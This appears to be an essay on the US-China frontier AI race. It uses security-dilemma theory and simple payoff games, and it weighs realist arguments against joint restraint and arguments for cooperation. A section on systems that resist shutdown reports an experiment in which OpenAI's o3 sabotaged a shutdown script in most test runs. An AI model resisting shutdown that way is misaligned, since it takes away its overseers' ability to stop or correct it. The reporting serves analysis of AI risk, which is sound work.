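# Realism, Naivety and Cooperation in the AI Arms Race

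## Arms races, the security dilemma and four simple games

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build it, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some people, including heads of these companies, think the competition is dangerous because a developer that fears being overtaken has less time to make its systems safe. They propose that the rivals hold back together. The usual reply is that this is naive because the other side will not stop and whoever slows down will lose.

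The exchange became unusually public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and cited Chinese experts who saw the two American camps as partners in a single policy of containing China.

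The experts had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. Beijing rejected his slowdown plan as a Cold War script, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, panellists at the same forum thought the two governments could cooperate on safety, for instance by notifying each other of AI accidents.

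Johnson predicts what China would do if America stopped, and the Chinese objection concerns who would gain from the terms on offer. None of these replies is really about whether joint restraint would be good. Johnson's prediction is open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls it a common intuition that China would carry on at much the same rate until it took the lead, but argues against it because Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones.

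### The rivals and what they compete over

The rivals are both governments and companies. The United States competes with China, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other within the United States, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do within China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. In this account the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The report cites Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, who urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win.

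But companies and governments compete under different conditions. If two American companies agree to slow down, their government could write the agreement into law and punish a company that broke it. No higher authority could do that for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Abraham and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that each government guides the choices of its own firms, which is not obviously true of either country.

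All of these races depend on computing power, which comes from the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Chips figured in Amodei's essay because they are physical objects with a supply chain that governments can try to control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat advanced chips much as arms controllers treat fissile material for bombs.

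Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it, has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Abraham and colleagues list it with misuse by third parties and instability between great powers as dangers that both countries would face, whichever one built the system.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international politics say that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can enforce their promises. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that, as a result, a cooperative policy that benefits everyone when all follow it may bring disaster to a state that follows it alone. States know this, so they may all end up worse off than they could be, even if they all want to keep things as they are. A government also cannot bind its successors, and a rival that is content today may have different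 leaders in ten years.

In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their weapons because the other side is doing the same. Hatz found that scholars mostly avoid using the term for the contest over AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a weapon. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for the military applications. The theory of arms races is still relevant to the wider contest, since it deals with rivals who fear falling behind, whatever they are building.

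States that want only to be safe can still get into such a race. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", gave the classic explanation in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group that lives alongside others without a common authority has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to be safe. That power makes its neighbours less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and the group then has more to worry about than before. Herz regarded the atomic stand-off of his day as an extreme case of a predicament as old as human society. The term now usually means a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that both arm though neither wants to attack. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) points out that a military alert or an alliance can set it off, as new weapons can.

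The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time, in his essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, included in a 1951 book. He put more weight on psychology, arguing that leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and cannot quite believe that anyone doubts it, so they read the other side's fearful reaction as aggression. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, report that he called this inability to enter into another's counter-fear the "irreducible dilemma". Butterfield thought that only historians could see both sides' motives clearly, after the fighting had ended. Herz was more hopeful and came to believe that superpowers could soften the security dilemma if they understood it.

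Britain and Germany before the First World War are a standard example, though they don't fit the theory neatly. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judged this view half correct. The German navy was indeed directed against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies, whether or not they intended it to. The rivalry therefore involved both a security dilemma and a real clash of aims.

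### Two things that "naive" can mean

Someone who calls a proposal for joint restraint naive may mean that the rival doesn't have good intentions, or that the rival wouldn't benefit from restraint. People often confuse these two claims, which require different evidence.

Butterfield soon faced the complaint about goodwill. In 1951 a critic in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought he carried Christian charity almost to excess, since the power of bad men is never negligible. The critic had a serious point. Booth and Wheeler recount that in the mid-1930s the British government was unsure what Nazi Germany wanted. Confronting Germany might inflame its nationalism, but reassuring it might let it gain a military advantage by rearming. In their usage, a government that has decided its rival is a definite threat no longer faces a security dilemma but a "strategic challenge", though it may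 have decided wrongly. They also quote the scholar Barry Posen, who advised that states must assume the worst because the worst is possible. If Posen is right, an argument for restraint should not rest on the rival's good intentions.

A thoroughly hostile government can still prefer a world in which neither side builds a system that might escape the control of both, and a government with no hostile aims may race because it does not dare to hold back alone. Evidence of a rival's ill will matters a great deal for guessing whether it would cheat or what it would do with a lead. But it does not determine whether the rival would be better off under joint restraint than in a joint race, which depends on how the rival ranks the possible outcomes.

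### Payoffs and the four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to write such rankings down. Suppose that each of two rivals, A and B, can either hold back or race. That makes four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what each is worth to a player: T for racing alone, R for joint restraint, P for a joint race and S for restraint alone. (The letters come from "temptation", "reward", "punishment" and "sucker's payoff".)

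| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets R, B gets R | A gets S, B gets T |
| **A races** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets P, B gets P |

Officials reasoned this way long before anyone drew the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage (T). If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off (P). The memorandum's writer recommended building but, as Jervis noticed, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R), an omission that was bound to make racing look best.

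Which game the rivals are in depends on how they rank the four payoffs.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race, though both would prefer joint restraint |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both hold back if each trusts the other to; otherwise both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Each tries to make the other give way; if neither does, both get their worst outcome |
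| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and there is nothing to negotiate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets T by racing and only R by holding back. If B races, A gets P by racing and only S by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get P, when both could have had R. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because each side still does better by racing. Playing the game repeatedly may change whether racing is the better choice.

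The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. In an arms race of this kind, neither side wants to race if the other holds back. The only reason to race is fear that the other side will, which is why the game is sometimes called a trust dilemma. Cooperation can still fail, because a hunter may fear that another will misunderstand the situation, lack the self-control to ignore a rabbit, or distrust a third hunter. Jervis adds that voicing a suspicion makes matters worse, since the others then expect the suspicious hunter to leave first. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a politician who announces that the rival will never stop makes it a little more likely that both sides keep racing.

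Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the worst outcome for a player is a joint race rather than being left behind. A player who is certain that the other will race should therefore hold back, which gives both players a reason to look reckless.

Deadlock is the only one of the four games in which the rivals have no shared interest in restraint, because both rank P above R. Better communication would not help, since they would still rather race even if they understood each other perfectly. If the United States and China are in Deadlock, the people who call joint restraint naive are right about the two countries' interests as well as their intentions. Rivals may also rank the outcomes differently from each other, and one player with Deadlock preferences is enough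 to prevent a deal.

An observer cannot tell from rivals' behaviour which game they are in. Two rivals racing flat out might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt where trust has failed, and in all three it is true that the other side will not stop. Each side's ranking of the outcomes also rests on estimates that well-informed people dispute. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, advocates and opponents disagreed about how bad S was. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

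In the RAND model, which game the countries are playing depends on such assumptions. Abraham and colleagues suppose that the first of two countries to reach AGI gets a larger prize than the other, that accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, and that if either accelerates, both suffer the same harm from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that harm, and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if the gain is smaller.

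Chicken and deadlock cannot arise in that model. Joint restraint is always better for both countries than a joint race, by exactly the shared harm from racing, which rules out deadlock. Once one country races, both already suffer that harm, so the other gains by racing too, which rules out chicken. Deadlock is possible only if an assumption is dropped, perhaps the one that both countries have the same prospects of winning. Chicken may arise if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely than one racer alone, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work.

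## The realist case that restraint between rivals is naive

Realism explains what states do by power and by fear under anarchy. Realists called plans for joint restraint naive long before anyone proposed one for AI. The British historian E. H. Carr made the charge in 1939, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer restated it as a deduction in the 1990s, and the strategist Colin Gray applied it to arms control.

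### Carr and the harmony of interests

Carr had spent twenty years in the British Foreign Office before he wrote *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), which was published as the Second World War began. In it he criticized people he called utopians, who had trusted the League of Nations, disarmament and world opinion to keep the peace after 1918. He thought they had wished for peace instead of studying how states behave. He traced the error to the harmony of interests, a doctrine from free-market economics that says people who pursue their own good also serve everyone else's. Utopians applied this to nations. If every nation has the same interest in peace, then one that threatens it must be foolish or wicked, and argument or moral pressure should persuade it to stop.

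Carr replied that nations may all want peace and still want incompatible things. Some want to keep the existing order without fighting, and others want to change it without fighting. Scholars now call the first group security-seeking states and the second revisionist states. An agreement to leave things as they are benefits security-seeking states and disadvantages revisionist ones. Carr added that comfortable powers tend to mistake their own interest for the general good and then accuse everyone else of selfishness.

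The claim that all countries share an interest in not losing control of AI is a harmony-of-interests argument, and a follower of Carr would ask who is ahead when the restraint begins. Beijing raised roughly that question when it called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script, so Carr's argument supports the plan's Chinese critics as much as its American ones. Carr also thought that pure realism gave people nothing to aim at, and he did not conclude that a satisfied power should simply outbuild its challengers. In the first edition of his book, he defended the Munich agreement of 1938 as a negotiated concession to a dissatisfied power. The concession failed disastrously, but it shows that a belief in clashing interests can lead to bargaining as well as to an arms race.

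### Mearsheimer's derivation

Carr's target was a mistaken belief. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, tried to show that even states with no bad intentions would compete. He started from five assumptions:

1. States live in anarchy.
2. Every state has some offensive military capability, so it can hurt the others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and good intentions can change quickly.
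4. The most basic aim of states is to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate, because rivals have reasons to hide their strength and their aims.

None of these produces competition alone, as Mearsheimer pointed out, and the fourth describes a purely defensive aim. Together they have three effects. States fear each other, because any of them might attack and nobody would rescue the victim. They rely on themselves and treat alliances as temporary. And they try to gain as much power as they can relative to other states, because the strongest state is the safest.

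Mearsheimer's prediction of the third effect makes him an offensive realist, one who expects states to seek dominance. He acknowledged that other realists disagree. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz start from much the same assumptions but expect states to seek enough security, usually by preserving the balance of power. So even realists who agree about anarchy and uncertainty dispute whether fear leads states to seek dominance.

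Mearsheimer was arguing against Western governments' hopes, in the early Clinton years, of building peace in Europe on international institutions. He defined institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, which states negotiate and must choose to obey. In his view, the strongest states shape these rules to suit their interests, so the rules have little influence of their own. Even NATO, he argued, kept the peace only because it expressed American power. By the same reasoning, a treaty on AI would last only as long as it suited the great powers that signed it.

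He named two obstacles to cooperation. States worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, and they worry about cheating. Cheating is more dangerous in military matters than in trade because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly and give the cheater a chance to inflict a decisive defeat.

Keohane and Martin (1995), who defend institutions, asked why major states would spend resources expanding them if they matter so little. By their account, Mearsheimer answered that ideology had blinded American policymakers. That answer is awkward for him because his fifth assumption is that states think strategically about their own survival.

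But Mearsheimer wrote that both rivals and allies cooperate. His example for rivals was the Cold War arms control agreements, which roughly matched the distribution of power and addressed worries about cheating. He thought such deals were hard to reach and harder to keep, and that they would not end the underlying competition. His theory alone therefore doesn't show that an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing is impossible.

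### Gray's two claims about arms control

Gray co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that still publishes much of the case against arms control. His first claim was that arms races are about politics. Gray's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), a posthumous collection, reprints a 1982 essay in which he attacked the idea that American and Soviet weapons programmes provoked each other. If they had, American restraint should have led to Soviet restraint.

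Gray thought the facts contradicted the idea that each side armed in response to the other. Soviet military spending had grown by roughly 4 per cent a year under Leonid Brezhnev, about as fast as the Soviet economy, whatever Washington did. Moscow planned in five-year cycles, and a major weapon took about ten years to develop. Neither side could have countered the other's programmes move by move, because the weapons to be countered did not yet exist. Domestic bargaining also shaped weapons programmes. The planned American force of 200 MX missiles, for instance, was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who feared that a larger force would look like preparation for a first strike.

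Gray accepted that a large rise in American spending would eventually affect the Soviet budget, and that Soviet forces tried to counter particular American weapons in the field. But he thought the root cause of the race was a political antagonism, partly geopolitical and partly ideological. This contradicts Herz's account of the security dilemma, in which the arming itself creates much of the fear. If Gray was right about a given rivalry, restraint by one side does not remove the cause of the race.

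His second claim, the main thesis of *House of Cards* (1992), is known as the arms control paradox. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, writes that arms control is impossible when it is needed and unnecessary when it is possible. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, illustrates the paradox with America's allies and rivals. The United States could easily agree on arms limits with Britain or France, but has no use for them. It might want limits with China and Russia, but those governments want to overturn the order that the United States wants to keep. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, calls it naive to hope that negotiation can bridge such differences, though he favours continuing regular talks.

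Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the case to a century of agreements. She lists five fallacies in American policy, including the beliefs that adversaries share American assumptions and will follow an American example. She writes that the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and largely stopped modernising its nuclear forces, and that no adversary did the same. She still ends with advice on how Washington should negotiate, including a team to watch for these fallacies.

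Other scholars disagree about whether restraint improves relations between rivals or better relations make restraint possible. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* describes the paradox as a jibe by Cold War critics and responds that pursuing restraint can itself improve political relations. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge's paper, thinks the record shows that hostility eases first and agreements follow. Dodge writes that the arms control process has no innate power to improve relations.

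The paradox also has a logical gap. It assumes that friendly states have no reason to race and that enemies have no reason to stop, which places all enemies in deadlock, only one of the four games. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, rivals are hostile enough to need an agreement and would still both be better off with one. Gray seems to have seen this in 1982, when he asked whether the superpowers had enough common interest for arms control to be of some use to both. He judged that the agreements of the 1970s had rested on too little common interest, but his judgment about that rivalry doesn't settle how much common interest rivals have over AI.

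The strength of the realist case also depends on what the restraint is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes Jervis's remark that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, a theory of it must rest on a theory of what causes war. Gray's theory was that political aims cause wars, so limits on weapons do little to prevent them. An AI agreement might instead be meant to prevent loss of control. Hostility between governments could make loss of control more likely by hurrying developers, but it is not the only cause.

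### The argument applied to AI

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known statement of the realist case for an AI race, a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to automate their own research and move in perhaps a year from human-level systems to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. He thought the first country to get there would have a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He compared a lead of a year or two to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

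Aschenbrenner thought an international safety treaty was fanciful because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand what they could win with it. Each would know that a few months of secret work might settle the contest, and would expect its rival to be tempted. The argument uses Mearsheimer's worry about cheating, but it depends mostly on a forecast that AI will move quickly from human level to superintelligence. If that took ten years, a government that caught its rival cheating would have time to respond.

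He also regarded a close race as dangerous, because neither side could pause to work on safety without risking falling behind. He therefore wanted the United States to build a large lead, give up part of it to make its systems safe, and offer China a deal once the outcome was clear. But if the United States cannot win by a wide margin, racing would lead to the situation he most feared.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, make a case that depends less on superintelligence. They borrow Gray's first claim and argue that technology races, too, are about politics. In their view, the United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means of getting them. To illustrate the power at stake, they cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos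 Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They then give four reasons against an agreement.

**China would cheat while the law bound the United States.** Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts and agencies to hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They think China would cheat as Germany did under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. If they are right about Chinese conduct, that is a good reason to reject any agreement that rests on promises alone, but it doesn't rule out one that the United States could check and could leave if it found a breach.

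**A laggard gains by slowing the leader.** China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. But it would have to cheat to get that benefit, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries really stopped where they stood. The argument is stronger against an agreement that capped capability, since China could then catch up to the cap without breaking any rule.

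**Nobody can count and cap a general-purpose technology.** A missile treaty limits the number of missiles, and inspectors can count them. But the same AI model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design with no change that an inspector could see. Some supporters of restraint agree that this is a serious difficulty. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint becomes harder when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and a technology is deeply embedded in both. It grants that AI fits this description very well.

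**Denial is the better policy.** The United States and its allies control the machines that make advanced chips, much of the software for designing them and many of the trained people. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on all of it, including access to chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that these chokepoints will last five to ten years.

The last two reasons are in tension. If computing power is too hard to track for a treaty to limit it, it should also be hard to deny to China, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men with allegedly disguising the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a leak does less harm under export controls than under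 a treaty, because the United States would not have slowed down and would not need Chinese consent. That is a fair point in favour of export controls, but it depends on governments being able to track chips to some extent, and a treaty could use that ability too.

Gray's evidence also fits AI less well than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. He relied on ten-year development times and a Soviet Union that built much the same forces whatever America did. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, and that American companies were offering R1 to customers within weeks. On this account, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk argues from the same dependence that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies. This argument doesn't show what Beijing would choose to do, but it weakens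 the claim that the other side will carry on at full speed regardless.

### From distrust to racing

The realist premises support two different conclusions: that a state should not rely on its rival's word, and that it should race. Anarchy and uncertain intentions largely support the first, but the second needs further premises about what racing achieves.

| Premise | Bearing on "do not trust" | Bearing on "race" |
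|---|---|---|
| No authority can enforce promises | Supports it | Leaves open an agreement that each side can check for itself |
| Intentions are uncertain and can change | Supports it | Leaves it open, since racing may also alarm a peaceful rival |
| The rival would cheat if it could | Supports it strongly | Supports it if the cheating would stay hidden long enough to matter |
| Being left behind is worse than a joint race | Irrelevant | Necessary once a state expects the rival to race |
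| A short lead brings a decisive advantage | Irrelevant | Supports it strongly |

The payoff letters show why the fourth premise matters so much. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. If the two choose at the same time, A can expect pR + (1 − p)S from holding back and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. Racing is the better choice when

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) > 0.

Distrust lowers p. If a government does not trust its rival at all, p is zero, the first term disappears, and racing is better only if P is greater than S. That is true in all of the four games except chicken.

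If the rivals are in a stag hunt, how much they distrust each other also matters. Suppose that restraint is worth 4 to A if B also holds back and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races. A should then hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If A could detect cheating early and catch up, restraint while B races might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall to one half. So a government can make restraint reasonable by improving its ability to detect cheating and catch up, even if it doesn't trust its rival any more than before.

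Mearsheimer's premises give less support to racing if AI can destroy the state that builds it. He argues that states seek power because they want above all to survive. Such a state has no reason to seek a kind of power that is more likely to destroy it than its rival is, though it may still race if it thinks the rival is the greater danger. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that real governments don't treat national survival as an absolute goal. He concludes that Mearsheimer's premises about survival, uncertain intentions and rational leaders are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions.

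### Systems that resist shutdown

Dodge and Hochberg conclude by recommending that the United States go "as quickly as possible", but they take the danger of the technology more seriously than that suggests. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the tests were contrived, but they still write that AI systems are, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of their own", and that any arms control framework must treat the models as possible agents.

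According to a note at the end of the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section with the shutdown experiment, from ideas one author developed in conversation with it. Claude's role doesn't explain the tension, since Hochberg highlights the same passage in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, a post on his website.

The two views are compatible. If China will build dangerous systems whatever the United States does, American restraint removes only part of the danger, and the best defence against a hostile AI system may be a better one, as Dodge and Hochberg believe. But this argument for speed works only if American speed adds little to the risk of losing control, or if that added risk is smaller than the risk of falling behind. They estimate neither risk. They also don't consider a policy that their own argument allows. If export controls can hold China back for five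 to ten years, the United States could use some of that time to learn how to keep its systems under control. Aschenbrenner, who trusted Beijing no more than they do, proposed using part of an American lead this way.

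## The case that rivals can cooperate out of self-interest

The main argument for cooperation between rivals starts from the premise that states live in anarchy and put their own safety first. Nuclear strategists developed it around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were heavily armed and deeply hostile to each other. The economist Thomas Schelling and the deterrence specialist Morton Halperin set it out in their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*.

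### Arms control between enemies

Schelling and Halperin wrote that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) lists three aims that they thought enemies could share: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Their definition of arms control covered treaties, unspoken understandings and steps that one side takes alone, and could even include building more of some weapons.

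The danger of surprise attack can give rivals an interest in cooperating. If each side can destroy the other's missiles by striking first, both have a reason to strike early in a crisis, for fear that the other will. If both forces are hard to destroy, neither side gains by striking first. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, therefore wanted to make each side's ability to retaliate more secure. By this logic, the United States might be safer if Soviet missiles were harder to destroy, even if Moscow remained hostile. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, notes that the early writers rarely said so outright.

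Jervis's "fundamental postulate of arms control" is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. This directly contradicts the assumption behind Gray's paradox that enemies have nothing to agree on. Even hardened cold warriors thought the superpowers could negotiate about something, but few had expected them to share an interest in weapons policy itself.

In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons to frighten the Soviet leadership into backing down. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reads it as advice to prepare a demonstration strike on Soviet territory, and finds it hard to reconcile with the book on arms control. Gavin argues that the United States pursued both stability and coercion, which often conflicted, because it wanted to protect distant allies as well as itself.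 Both sides wanted to avoid war, but each also had interests that gave it reason to run risks.

American policy still combines competition and cooperation. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes nuclear cooperation with Russia and China as a way to improve American security amid broader competition, but calls the near-term prospects dim because of both countries' past behavior.

### Cooperation as self-help

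Glaser, an American political scientist and defensive realist, turned this reasoning into a general argument in *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help*, published in the winter of 1994–95. He agreed with Mearsheimer that states must look after themselves and cannot be sure of each other's motives, but he denied that they should therefore compete. A state should choose whichever policy leaves it safer, and an arms race has dangers of its own. The state might lose the race, and even if it wins, it may have frightened a rival that wanted only security into becoming more aggressive.

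Glaser treated cheating in the same way. A state has to compare the danger of signing an agreement and falling behind a cheat with the danger of refusing to sign and falling behind in an open race. Which danger is greater depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Where defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and it can survive some cheating. But where attack is easier, an arms race may be the better choice under Glaser's realism.

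Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, replied to a later book in which Glaser extended the theory. He doubted that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, but he set that objection aside to ask whether the theory would be useful if it were correct. Glaser describes what rational states should do, and by his own account great powers have often acted differently. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that destroyed them. The first government to take Glaser's advice would therefore have to deal with reckless states, and even if none of its current rivals were reckless, one might appear later. Mearsheimer thought that such a government would be wise to seek far more power than any other state, and to consider preventive war against a rising rival.

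Any AI agreement would have to outlast the leaders who signed it, so changes of government are a serious problem. But Mearsheimer's alternative has the same problem, because he admits that a state which goes on the offensive to protect itself will probably make its reckless rivals feel more threatened and behave more aggressively. Glaser also had to persuade nearly all the great powers at about the same time, whereas an agreement to slow frontier AI might begin with two.

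### Reassurance and costly signals

If two rivals would each hold back if the other did, each needs to convince the other that it would. Saying so isn't enough, because a government with hostile plans would say the same thing.

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start cooperating, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a conciliatory step, takes it without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a larger step, and if not, it has lost little. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. This distinguishes GRIT from unilateral disarmament, which critics sometimes confused it with.

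Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement may have helped, but the three governments had been negotiating over testing for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both superpowers the previous October.

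The political scientist Andrew Kydd later explained that a conciliatory step of this kind should change a rival's mind if a security-seeking state would take it but a state with hostile plans would not. Such a step is called a costly signal.

For example, suppose that a joint race is worth 2 to B, and that B is considering a concession that would persuade A to hold back. A security-seeking B would then hold back too, and this joint restraint would be worth 4 to it. A hostile B would race alone, which would also be worth 4 to it. Either kind of government therefore gains 2 if A believes it. Suppose also that the concession is to scrap tanks that are useful mainly for invading A. A security-seeking government might lose 1 by scrapping them, since it had no plans to invade, while a hostile one might lose 3. Only the security-seeking government would gain overall, so A can infer from the concession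 that B is security-seeking.

The signal can work even if some hostile governments would fake it. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be hostile or security-seeking, and A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will too. If every security-seeking government would make the concession and a quarter of hostile ones would fake it, the concession raises A's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. If half of hostile governments would fake it, A's confidence rises only to two-thirds, which is not enough for A to hold back.

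Bowen (2021) points out in *Getting Your Message Across* that governments have incentives to manipulate the signals they send, so faking is a real worry. Kydd's condition also exposes a weakness in Osgood's plan. A small, reversible step is safe because it gives away little, but that also makes it safe for a hostile government to take. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists think states must assume the worst, so that even peaceful ones end up competing, while other scholars think peaceful states can always find a signal that gives away enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and remark that there had been little empirical work on the question.

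A pause in training an AI model is a weak signal by Kydd's standard because the developer can resume the next day. A government that planned to race would lose much more by dismantling computing hardware or letting its rival's inspectors see how the hardware is used.

### Gorbachev's concessions

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent some signals that required little sacrifice and others that required a lot. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda and went on testing, and he resumed tests in 1987. Later that year he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors onto its bases. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces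 by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The following year he let the communist governments there fall.

Kydd uses these events as his main example. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed the tanks and the allied territory, so giving them up was good evidence that he had no such plan.

Many realists, however, think Moscow retreated because it was losing, as the stagnating Soviet economy could no longer support an arms race with a much richer rival. An exhausted government might retreat whatever its long-term aims, if only to recover its strength. On this view, pressure brought about the concessions, and the United States was right not to slow down first.

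The two readings are partly compatible, since weakness can explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the competition, while the West could still learn something about his aims from the form of his concessions. But they suggest different policies towards China, which is not in the position the Soviet Union was in by 1988. Jervis, writing while Gorbachev was still in power, thought that changes inside the Soviet Union had done more for arms control than shifts in the balance of power. His explanation is awkward for realists who credit American pressure. It also gives less reason to hope for an AI agreement with the present Chinese leadership, because it suggests that the great advances in arms control came when the rival's political system changed. Jervis added that some progress might have been possible without such extensive changes.

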